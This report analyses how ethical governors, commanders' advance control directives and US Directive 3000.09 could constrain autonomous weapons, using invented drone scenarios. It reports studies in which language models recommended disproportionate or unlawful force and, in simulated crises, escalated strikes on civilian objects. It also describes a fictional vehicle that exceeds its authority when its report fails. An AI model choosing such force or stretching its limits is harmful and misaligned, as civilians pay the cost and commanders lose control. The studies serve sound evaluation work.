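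A limit on each attack doesn't limit the total. Ten missiles that are each expected to kill 0.4 people would all pass a cap of one expected death per attack, but together they would be expected to kill four people. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which reviews the governor's successors, notes that they judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a running measure of how far a machine's behaviour has strayed. A second cap covering the whole mission would be simpler. Drones that can't communicate would each need a share of that cap, since none could tell how much the others had used.

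Critics have also complained that the governor would block too many attacks. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) warns that it could become a "choke" that prevents many legitimate attacks and makes the weapon useless to an army. Arkin and colleagues intended the governor to be a bottleneck that forces a second opinion before any use of lethal force. But holding fire can also lead to deaths. If a governor blocks an attack on the rocket launchers in the valley, they can fire on the infantry at dawn.

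### Weapons that can change their effect

The 2009 governor chose among complete weapons and never changed a warhead's power. It would need different hardware to adjust the blast of a single-warhead drone like those in the valley.

| What can change | Latest moment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapon to use | Release | In service, usually with a person choosing |
| Fuze setting | Before release for many bombs, in flight for the Switchblade 300 | In service |
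| Aim point | Seconds before impact | In service on guided weapons |
| How much of the explosive detonates | Shortly before detonation, in principle | In service on some nuclear bombs, set before release; conventional types mainly in tests |

A selectable fuze can reduce the harm around a target by delaying the explosion until the warhead has buried itself. If the ground is soft, the earth absorbs much of the blast and many of the fragments. Aircrews can already set this delay from the cockpit for some guided bombs, and software could set it the same way.

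A variable-yield warhead can change the size of its explosion. One conventional design can either detonate all of its explosive or burn part of it, which releases energy more slowly, before detonating the rest. Reducing the charge that detonates shrinks the damaged area by a smaller proportion, because the distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass. Detonating a tenth of the charge gives 46% of the full radius and 22% of the area. Fragments may fly beyond that radius.

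Some weapons reduce harm without an adjustable setting. The United States has bombs with carbon-fibre cases, which throw fewer dangerous fragments than steel ones, and a version of the Hellfire missile that kills with blades instead of explosive. Their effect is fixed, which makes them easier to predict but means someone has to choose them before take-off.

Moving the aim point often requires no new hardware. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) discusses whether a weapon could work out which corner of a building to strike to reduce the harm if a child walks in after launch. This is probably the best case for a governor, because a person may have no time to compare the options. The commander has already chosen the building, and the software changes only how the weapon strikes it.

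Adjustable warheads are safest if software can only reduce their force. The commander would then approve the largest effect at launch. She would still have to judge the attack at full power unless the adjustment mechanism was very reliable, since a fault might detonate the whole charge. A weaker strike may also fail to destroy the target, and if a second is needed, the two together could do more harm than a single strong one.

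### What became of the governor

The Pentagon gave little sign of wanting to put the governor on a weapon. Arkin told Hyman that he had handed in the project and didn't know whether the department planned to use it. Other researchers adapted the idea for uses outside war. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a version that monitors conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

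Arkin has since returned to weapons with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and colleagues, including engineers from Lockheed Martin, proposes a way to score how ready a weapon is for a particular kind of mission. The team would simulate many variants of the mission and record how the weapon senses targets, interprets its surroundings and attacks. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it only just meets the law's requirements, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Letters can mark behaviour that goes further than the law requires, including double intention.

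The paper's example is the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi. Varying the scenario could expose errors that a single run in 2009 could not, such as a hospital missing from the map or a taxi full of people. The paper sets out the method but doesn't report scores for any weapon.

### Testing language models on the use of force

A governor can apply only the rules that somebody has turned into formulas. A language model can read rules in ordinary prose and apply them to situations nobody foresaw, so it might supply some of the judgement a governor lacks. Researchers have begun to test this with written questions and simulations, but none of these tests put a model in control of a real weapon.

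Models do fairly well on tests of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics. The best two averaged 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%, while guessing would score about 33%. One question describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the strike may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, which is the judgement the governor lacks.

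*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead asked nine language models to recommend actions in 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and measured how often those actions complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 92.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did worst at 31.0%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, more than any other type. Military lawyers wrote the scoring checklists, but three of the nine tested models applied them, which may have raised those models' scores. Companies have released stronger models since these tests in early 2026.

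The results for small models matter most for a drone that has lost its link, because it has to run its software on board. Li and colleagues compressed the small models to make them faster, which cut Llama's average decision time from 26.8 to 17.1 seconds but also lowered its compliance to 7.5%. The invented drone that first sees a child from 600 metres away hits its target 20 seconds later, so the compressed model's decision would come just before impact, too late for the drone to pull out safely, and would usually be non-compliant. Explicit step-by-step reasoning helped models avoid violations, but a diving drone wouldn't have time for it.

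A model may also choose more harmful actions as a conflict goes on. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models acting for the countries involved. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall had assigned a number of civilian deaths to each action, and the average for the chosen actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

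Designers could combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose attacks and a governor check them. The model couldn't raise a cap that the governor enforced, however long the conflict lasted. Li and colleagues found that most violations happened because models failed to recognise that a rule applied. A fixed prohibition on striking any hospital marked on the map would catch some of those violations, but it would miss an attack on a school that a village had turned into a clinic the week before, unless somebody had updated the map or the model identified the clinic in the drone's camera footage.

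## Advance control directives: writing the commander's intent into the weapon

A governor needs rules for each mission as well as the permanent rules from the law of war. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposes that commanders write the mission rules in an "advance control directive". The commander signs this document before launch, and it sets out what the weapon may do in foreseeable circumstances. The directive is meant for weapons that nobody can supervise as they act, because they are out of contact, react faster than a person can follow, or do so little for weeks that anyone watching stops paying attention.

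### The medical model

Advance care directives, which appeared in the 1970s, let patients refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation before they become too ill to decide. The directives later guide the doctors and relatives who act for the patients. Devitt sees them as a precedent for deciding in advance what others will do, even where people may die, and remaining responsible for it.

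Devitt reports that advance directives in medicine have some benefit, for instance to dementia patients, but that a wealth of evidence shows they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients can't foresee every combination of illness and treatment, and decisions near the end of life change as quickly as the patient's condition. Devitt warns armies to take this seriously, but answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that the machine won't later depart from the agreement.

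The comparison is weak in two other ways. A patient's directive governs the patient's own body, whereas a commander's governs people who never agreed to it. A doctor reading a care directive at the bedside can see when the patient's situation differs from the one it describes, but only software applies the control directive at the moment of an attack.

### Who writes the directive and who answers for it

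Devitt proposes that the commander work with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists, and experts in simulation and operations. The commander who signs the directive needs a thorough knowledge of the weapon. More senior officers need a summary of the weapon's main decision points, and the higher commander accepts ultimate responsibility for using it.

The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply. It would also record the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk, and state who is responsible for each function. It would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the weapon must keep. The team also has to decide what the weapon should leave undone. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should give away its position to help people on a stranded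 boat.

The team checks its choices in simulation, at a speed people can follow. It slows down the simulation for a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speeds it up for an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks. The team watches what the system does, adjusts the limits and runs the mission again. It can also delay messages or corrupt sensor readings to see how the system handles bad information. After the real mission, the commander gets the weapon's log as soon as contact resumes.

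This preparation is meant to make a particular person responsible for what the weapon does. Devitt argues that a commander is morally responsible only if she decided freely, knew the relevant facts and was able to act on her intent. If her staff showed her only the favourable test results, her signature would mean little, like the consent of a misled patient. Devitt contrasts this with proposed Australian rules for self-driving cars, which would make the software company liable while the car drives itself. She thinks war is different because force is a political act, and other states need to know who ordered it.

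A commander who signs a directive may take the blame for what the weapon does without having control over it, especially if she has had no time to study the directive. The brigade in the valley wants the launchers silent by dawn, which leaves little time for rehearsals. Devitt expects armies to build a library of earlier directives that they can adapt, which would help if the new mission resembles an old one. Her chapter proposes these directives but reports no trial of one on a weapon.

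### A specimen directive

In this invented example, helicopters will cross enemy-held farmland at about 04:00. An uncrewed aircraft carrying four small guided missiles flies ahead of them to attack mobile air-defence launchers. The central part of its directive might read:

| Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop launchers from firing at the helicopters |
| Target | Tracked launchers of one named type whose radar has transmitted within the past minute |
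| Area | A rectangle of 6 by 10 kilometres, except within 500 metres of either village |
| Time | Attack only between 03:30 and 04:15, then return |
| Number of engagements | At most three, with one missile for each launcher |
| Distance from people | Hold fire if the camera shows more than three people within 100 metres of the launcher |
| Link loss | Before 03:30, return. After 03:30, continue under the same limits, but make at most one more attack |
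| Everything else | Hold fire unless every condition above is met |

The rule about people allows for a launcher's crew of three, who often stand outside it. The camera can't tell soldiers from civilians at night, so a limit of zero people would rule out attacks on most of the launchers. The rule on link loss allows only one more attack once nobody can step in.

At 03:35, the link fails. Shelling has just driven one crew from its launcher, leaving the radar running. At 03:50, three people from a village 700 metres away are draining diesel from the launcher's tank.

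The aircraft finds a launcher of the right type, with its radar on, inside the permitted area and at a permitted time. Three people are within 100 metres. Every condition the software can test is met, so the aircraft fires. The missile probably kills three civilians and destroys a launcher that had nobody to operate it. The crew might have come back, so the attack isn't militarily pointless, but a commander who could see the scene would probably have waited.

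The mission's stated purpose was a reason to wait, because an empty launcher doesn't threaten helicopters. But the software couldn't test whether an attack would serve that purpose. The instruction to hold fire in any case the commander hadn't permitted didn't help either, because this scene fell within what the commander had permitted.

The staff could add a rule that the weapon may strike only a launcher that has moved in the past five minutes. That would protect people around abandoned launchers, but it would also spare a launcher waiting in ambush. In Devitt's scheme, the weapon compares what it senses with the scenarios in its directive, so another rule could make it hold fire when the two differ too much. This would help if a crowd had gathered or a river had flooded, but it would do little to protect the villagers, because from the air three people beside a launcher look like the crew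 in the rehearsals.

### Delegating intent instead of listing actions

In their 2026 paper *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth and colleagues credit Devitt with the title term but use it differently. They start from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leaving the method to them. A robot under this kind of command could work out steps that nobody had written down, or divide its mission among other machines. Hepworth and colleagues want designers to give the robot constraints and preferences like those that shape the commander's own decisions, and they don't try to predict everything it will do.

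They illustrate this with a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

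Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the order didn't cover what to do if the message failed, and in the story the 5% is both the point at which the vehicle should report back and the limit of its authority. That ambiguity would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose the aircraft in the specimen has used its one remaining attack and then finds another launcher. If it may relax a limit to serve the wider mission, it fires again, and approval or disapproval afterwards can't undo the harm to anyone there. A directive for a weapon therefore has to state which limits are absolute.

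The paper also revises Robert Bunker's earlier assessment of whether the principles of mission command apply to machines. Bunker answered "yes and no" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change these to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and draw on their own story to justify the change. A story can show that the idea is coherent, but the vehicle in this one succeeds because they wrote it that way.

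### Orders that a machine can read

It is hard to put intent into words that produce the right result, even when nobody is in danger. Devitt recounts that in 2022 a magazine's designer tried hundreds of phrases before an image generator produced a suitable picture of an astronaut. A commander could refine her wording by trial and error in simulation, but not during an attack.

One solution is to write orders in a formal language that software can check. Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School did this for unmanned vessels in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018). They describe a mission as a series of goals, each with one next step for success and another for failure. An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, allows software to check before launch that the mission has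 a valid structure and suits the vessel. They demonstrated the method in simulations, including a mission to search areas and collect a sample. A check like this could catch a directive with no instruction for link loss, but it would pass the specimen's rule about people, because that rule is consistent even though it lets the aircraft kill the villagers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much broader design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, meant for AI systems in business and government as well as for weapons. A military planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules a computer can apply. Each rule gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must send. The rules take effect once an officer approves them, and the system records who approved them. Before each act, a software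 gate checks the rules and can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a named person.

Some of these rules run on a dedicated chip inside the vehicle, so they still apply when the link is down. If the commander cancels the mission while the link is down, the cancellation can't take effect until contact returns. Until then, the vehicle may act only within the limits on area, time and target type that the officer set. The design also includes software that learns from officers' earlier decisions. It may tighten a limit or require further approval, but it can't loosen a limit by itself.

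A gate of this kind would stop the aircraft from making a second attack after losing its link, however useful that attack seemed, but it wouldn't save the villagers. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that anything the clauses omit remains unconstrained. They leave the commander and a legal officer to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. For some classes of attack, they suggest requiring both officers to approve before the weapon can fire. If the weapon is out of contact, neither officer can approve a target it has just found, so this rule would in practice prohibit those attacks.

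For weapons, the architecture is still only a design. Its worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but have not reported results. An advance directive matters most when the gate can't reach its control system, but they list as unresolved how the gate should behave then and how long its last instructions should remain valid.

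### Measuring whether a weapon follows intent

The US programme ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is trying to develop tests for autonomous weapons but does not build them. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a weapon is to handle it. Adherence to the commander's intent is central to the programme. DARPA justified this in its call for proposals on the practical ground that systems in its recent programmes had performed better when developers explicitly built in military values. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

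*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents test results from closely related work, in which a simulated quadcopter had to search an area and report military equipment such as a mobile radar. DARPA paid for the research, and several of the researchers work for Kitware, one of the seven ASIMOV contractors, although the paper doesn't name the programme.

Diller and colleagues broke five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things a computer can observe in a simulation. They then ran the drone through 215 versions of its mission, varying its direction of approach, how well hidden the targets were, and how many civilians there were and how close they were. The drone was good at recognising enemy vehicles, civilians and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easy versions. Diller and colleagues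 conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be.

The drone already recognised civilians well, so better recognition wouldn't have solved this. The paper lists three conditions for engaging a target: a confident detection, several views from different angles and a consistent label. None of them concerns people nearby, so the drone may have had no rule about them. A commander would want a rehearsal to reveal such an omission before anybody used the drone, and this test did.

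The closest the test came to measuring intent was a pair of runs that differed only in which target had priority. The drone changed its search and route to match. This shows that it responded to one kind of instruction, but not that it could recognise when an instruction had stopped making sense.

Each task has a difficulty rating, and a drone's score for a run is the rating of the easiest task it passed. In the paper's worked example, a drone that passes tasks rated 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the task rated 30 but still passes the other two, its score rises to 50. The failure also lowers a separate confidence figure from 100% to about 67%, but anyone who looks only at the score would rank the run with the failure higher.

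Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, have considered how to combine many ethical measures into one judgement. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that people define the measures beforehand, a computer explores a huge number of scenarios, and the commander then chooses from a few options. The computer would give more weight to measures that vary in informative ways, so casualties would count for less if they were similarly high in every scenario. That may help to rank options, but it could hide that all of them are unacceptable. The proposal also assumes that good measures of ethical harm already exist, and finding them is much of the difficulty.

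### Trusting a weapon as far as a soldier

Commanders already send soldiers where they can't contact them, with orders that can't cover every situation. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army officer, argues that a commander should trust an autonomous weapon only as far as she would trust a trained soldier. Training gives her grounds to expect lawful decisions from a soldier she can't see, and testing would have to give her equally good grounds for relying on the weapon. This standard is demanding but doesn't require perfection, which no soldier could achieve.

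The usual objection is that soldiers can recognise when an order no longer fits. A lieutenant who found the launcher would probably notice the fuel cans and realise that these people weren't its crew. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that a machine can follow its orders exactly and still do something people would find plainly wrong. Armies value the ability to depart from a plan, and Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

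Soldiers don't always use that ability well. They panic, take revenge or shoot at shapes in the dark, while a weapon that can't depart from its directive can't do so out of anger. Evaluations should therefore compare what soldiers and weapons actually do in the same situations. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* similarly suggests testing military AI as armies test junior staff officers, on how well it interprets intent and copes with ambiguity. For a weapon, such a test should include scenes its developers have never seen, like the villagers with their fuel cans.

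An onboard language model that passed might recognise the villagers and hold fire, but because it interprets its directive, it could also misinterpret it. Devitt's commander can take responsibility in advance because the weapon won't deviate from what she approved, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want a machine that can improvise. The two ideas are compatible if the weapon may use its own interpretation only to hold fire or use less force. It would then sometimes spare a launcher that goes on to shoot down a helicopter, and the commander would have to accept that risk when she signed the directive.

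Familiarity can also make people trust a machine for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers think it has grown fond of him, but it follows him because its software gives too much weight to familiar data. Unlike a soldier's loyalty, this habit doesn't help a commander predict how the vehicle will behave under fire.

Errors also spread differently among autonomous weapons than among human officers. If one lieutenant misjudges the people beside a launcher, the lieutenant in the next valley may not, but a hundred aircraft with the same software and directive would all make the same mistake and fire.

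## US Directive 3000.09: engineering for what the commander intended

It is best to find an error shared by a hundred aircraft before anyone fields them. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 specifies what must happen before fielding, including what the armed services must build into an autonomous weapon, how they must test it and which officials must approve it. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

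### Which version is in force

The department issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In July Just Security described the update as pending, and there was no public sign of it by early December, so the 2023 text seems to still be in force.

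The memorandum could make the updated directive either looser or stricter. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and officials might count some of the directive's approvals among those barriers. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A loitering munition with no radio link wouldn't meet that definition after launch.

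### Human judgment without approval of each attack

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) is the directive's current text. Its central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 17-term glossary doesn't define this phrase.

The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It applies to the weapon's design and leaves open when people use their judgement. The commander in the valley uses hers when she chooses the search area, time limit and target profile, and when she approves the launch. Reviewers check whether a design allows for judgement in both the planning and the use of the weapon, so judgement used in planning counts. The directive also explains how to get autonomous weapons approved, a procedure that would be pointless if a person had to approve every target.

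### When force counts as unintended

The directive aims to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could cause an "unintended engagement". The term covers attacks on the wrong target and also collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

On the natural reading, the damage has to be consistent with all three, so the strictest one sets the limit. Suppose lawyers judge that three civilian deaths wouldn't be excessive for an attack, the rules of engagement allow one, and the commander has ordered that there be none. A single death would then make the attack an unintended engagement, even though it was lawful.

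The definition doesn't cover too much force against the right target. If three of the valley drones dive on one launcher in an empty clearing and the first wrecks it, the other two waste their warheads on a target the commander intended to hit. The definition also doesn't protect people included in a commander's very broad order, like the one near Bakhmut. Only the directive's separate instruction to obey the law of war protects them.

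The directive requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to zero. A weapon that never attacks would not meet this requirement. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

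### Finish in time, stop or ask

An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

Under this rule, if a dive takes 20 seconds and the time limit is thirty minutes, the software should refuse to start a dive after 29 minutes and 40 seconds. The drone also has to detect that it is about to break a limit, which false navigation signals can prevent.

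The rule names only two limits, time and area. It doesn't mention the warhead, the aim point, or the number of munitions for each target, though a programme could treat any of them as another relevant constraint. Before development starts, reviewers also check that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". This check could cover an aim point next to a clinic wall, but only if someone on the programme thinks to test for it.

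### What happens when contact is lost

The 2012 version explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that had lost communications from selecting targets no operator had chosen. The 2023 text has no such sentence.

Other clauses have some of the same effect. The glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists says the 2012 version did, so designers have to plan for them. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails also has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs approval from senior officials. If a weapon is required to either stop or ask its operator, its only option is to stop when it has no way to ask.

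By definition, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed. Since jamming can cause a failure, a drone that can receive an abort command only by radio arguably doesn't qualify. A Patriot battery fits the definition better, because its crew can disable the equipment by hand.

### Testing

Before fielding a weapon, the services must test its hardware and software, then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The results should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and keeps to its limits, but the directive doesn't define that phrase either.

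Testing continues after the weapon enters service. If engineers change the software, they must show that they haven't weakened any critical safety feature. Each new operating state, such as searching, diving or breaking off, may need its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again. In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, a transition from standby to ready set off the launch. The directive now requires controls that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does.

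Reviewers must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Shared software helps because one update can correct every aircraft except those already in flight without a link.

### Who has to approve, and which weapons are exempt

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

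This senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, or to non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment. The directive also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. Patriot appears to fit this exemption, although its automatic mode contributed to the deaths of friendly airmen. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements.

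Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how soldiers intend to use it. Under the directive, an operator who chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but one who chooses only a model of tank has not. The valley drones are therefore autonomous, because they search for a model of launcher. If the staff had just watched three launchers park in a clearing and sent the drones to search only there, the mission might count as semi-autonomous. A weapon designed for both uses still needs the senior review. Just Security argues that the pending update should tighten these definitions because people routinely confuse the categories.

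The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to announce it. It is also unclear how often the review takes place. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a finding from 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a defense official declined to comment on individual weapons.

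### The valley drone in front of reviewers

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the drone from the valley, which has one warhead, a camera and a radio link that an enemy could jam. The drone attacks instead of defending a base or vehicle, so the exemptions don't apply.

| Requirement | What a reviewer could measure | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the time and area | How often test drones attack late or outside the boundary, with and without false navigation signals | Whether forty square kilometres and thirty minutes suit the mission |
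| Stop or ask | How often drones break off when they can't finish within a limit, and how long a question takes to reach the operator | Which other constraints are relevant |
| Few unintended engagements | How often drones attack lorries, or launchers with dummies placed beside them | How many such attacks are acceptable |
| Withstand an enemy | Results against decoys, jamming and camouflage | Which countermeasures an enemy is likely to use |
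| Allow human judgment | How well trained officers predict which objects the drones will attack | Whether that understanding is "appropriate" |

The measurements can only be interpreted for a particular place, because the share of wrong matches depends on how many launchers and civilian vehicles are there. In a hypothetical test, the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. In a valley with three launchers and 60 lorries, it will match an average of 2.7 launchers and 0.3 lorries, so one match in ten will be a lorry. On a market day with the same three launchers but 600 lorries, it will match an average of 3 lorries, so more than half its matches will be wrong and the weapon will no longer be acceptable.

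The directive partly addresses this by requiring a new senior review if the intended environment differs so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Somebody has to decide whether a market day is different enough. To establish with 95% confidence that the software's error rate is no worse than one in 200, testers would need to show it about 600 varied lorries and record no mistakes.

The commander's intent is harder to test, because the three officials never meet most of the commanders who will use the drone. They can check that a commander will be able to enter a boundary and a time limit, but not whether she will choose sensible ones.

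### The dispute over a flexible standard

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-recognition experiments, directed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when the department revised it in 2023. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive sets requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

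A flexible standard can suit very different weapons. A ship facing dozens of missiles may have seconds to fire, and could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. A drone circling for half an hour usually leaves time for a person to approve a strike, so a rule loose enough for the ship would be too loose for the drone. The US delegation at the Geneva talks has defended "appropriate" as a flexible term for this reason. The directive also limits the designer through firmer requirements about time, area and testing.

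Critics reply that without a definition, nobody can tell whether a weapon meets a standard. Human Rights Watch calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns that autonomous weapons raise. The revision gave officials a flowchart showing how to get approval, and experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw the clearer review process as encouragement to build autonomous weapons.

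The lack of published decisions seems a bigger problem than the vague wording. Courts often apply vague words like "reasonable", and their rulings gradually clarify what those words mean. If the Pentagon published even a summary of each review, outsiders could see what it had accepted as appropriate for a missile interceptor and for a loitering munition. The department that wants the weapon now also decides, mostly in private, whether people have enough control over it.

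### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the directive into law. It added a framework for autonomous weapons to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, and on 10 June voted 18–9 to send the bill to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the framework largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also draws on proposals by Senator Mark Kelly, whose bill was the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology rather than trying to stop these weapons.

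The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added a list of features:

| Committee's requirement | Closest rule in the 2023 directive | Difficulty for the valley drone |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the weapon | Required for some exemptions, not for every autonomous weapon | Needs a working link |
| A way to intervene or terminate | Clear procedures for deactivating functions | The command may arrive too late or not at all |
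| Fail-safes that enable manual control | General safety mechanisms | Nobody can fly it by hand without a link |
| Enough monitoring data for the controller | Feedback on the weapon's status | Jamming can cut off the data |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Technology that relevant staff can audit | The explosion may destroy the records |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Monitoring after fielding | Units have to notice and report near misses |

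How the law affects weapons that lose contact depends on how strictly the department reads the list. If a means of intervention has to work throughout the flight, the law would rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its link. If the drone only has to carry a receiver for an abort command, it would still comply with the law even though jamming could make the receiver useless.

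Records would help investigators settle questions like what the Zaporizhzhia drone was attacking. A drone could transmit its record before impact or store it in a part built to survive. The repository could also help crews if their training included test findings from it, like those about Patriot's misclassified tracks.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would effectively override the update the president ordered. That is probably true of the listed features, because the department can't use a directive to remove what the law requires. It is less true of human judgment, because the text bars lethal force applied without appropriate levels of human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), and the department could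 still change what it treats as appropriate.

The House committee's bill dealt with software that advises people. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes an amendment requiring updated policy for AI that influences decisions about force, including "weaponeering", the choice of which weapons to use and how many. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover a program that recommends a large bomb to an officer who approves it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

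O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that during the US war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the Pentagon's Maven targeting software had used old information from when the school was part of a military compound. If he is right, an abort button on the missile would not have helped unless somebody had noticed the mistake in time.

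### The compromise bill and the test office

The committee's bill stalled in the full Senate. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a 50–46 vote on 14 July in favor of beginning debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Negotiators later produced a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) puts the compromise bill's total at $1.141 trillion.

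It is not yet clear whether the compromise bill keeps the framework for autonomous weapons. No section heading in its titles on procurement or on research and testing mentions the framework, but negotiators could have placed it elsewhere in the bill. On 9 December, Myers (2026) still described the text as a draft in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*. Both chambers have to pass it before the president can sign it. If the final law leaves the framework out, the department can still change or drop the directive's requirements on its own.

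The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic testing and approves test plans for major programmes. Under the Senate committee's text, this office would also have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The compromise bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, but that section wouldn't pay for test equipment such as 600 lorries, a jammer and enough drones to allow for crashes.

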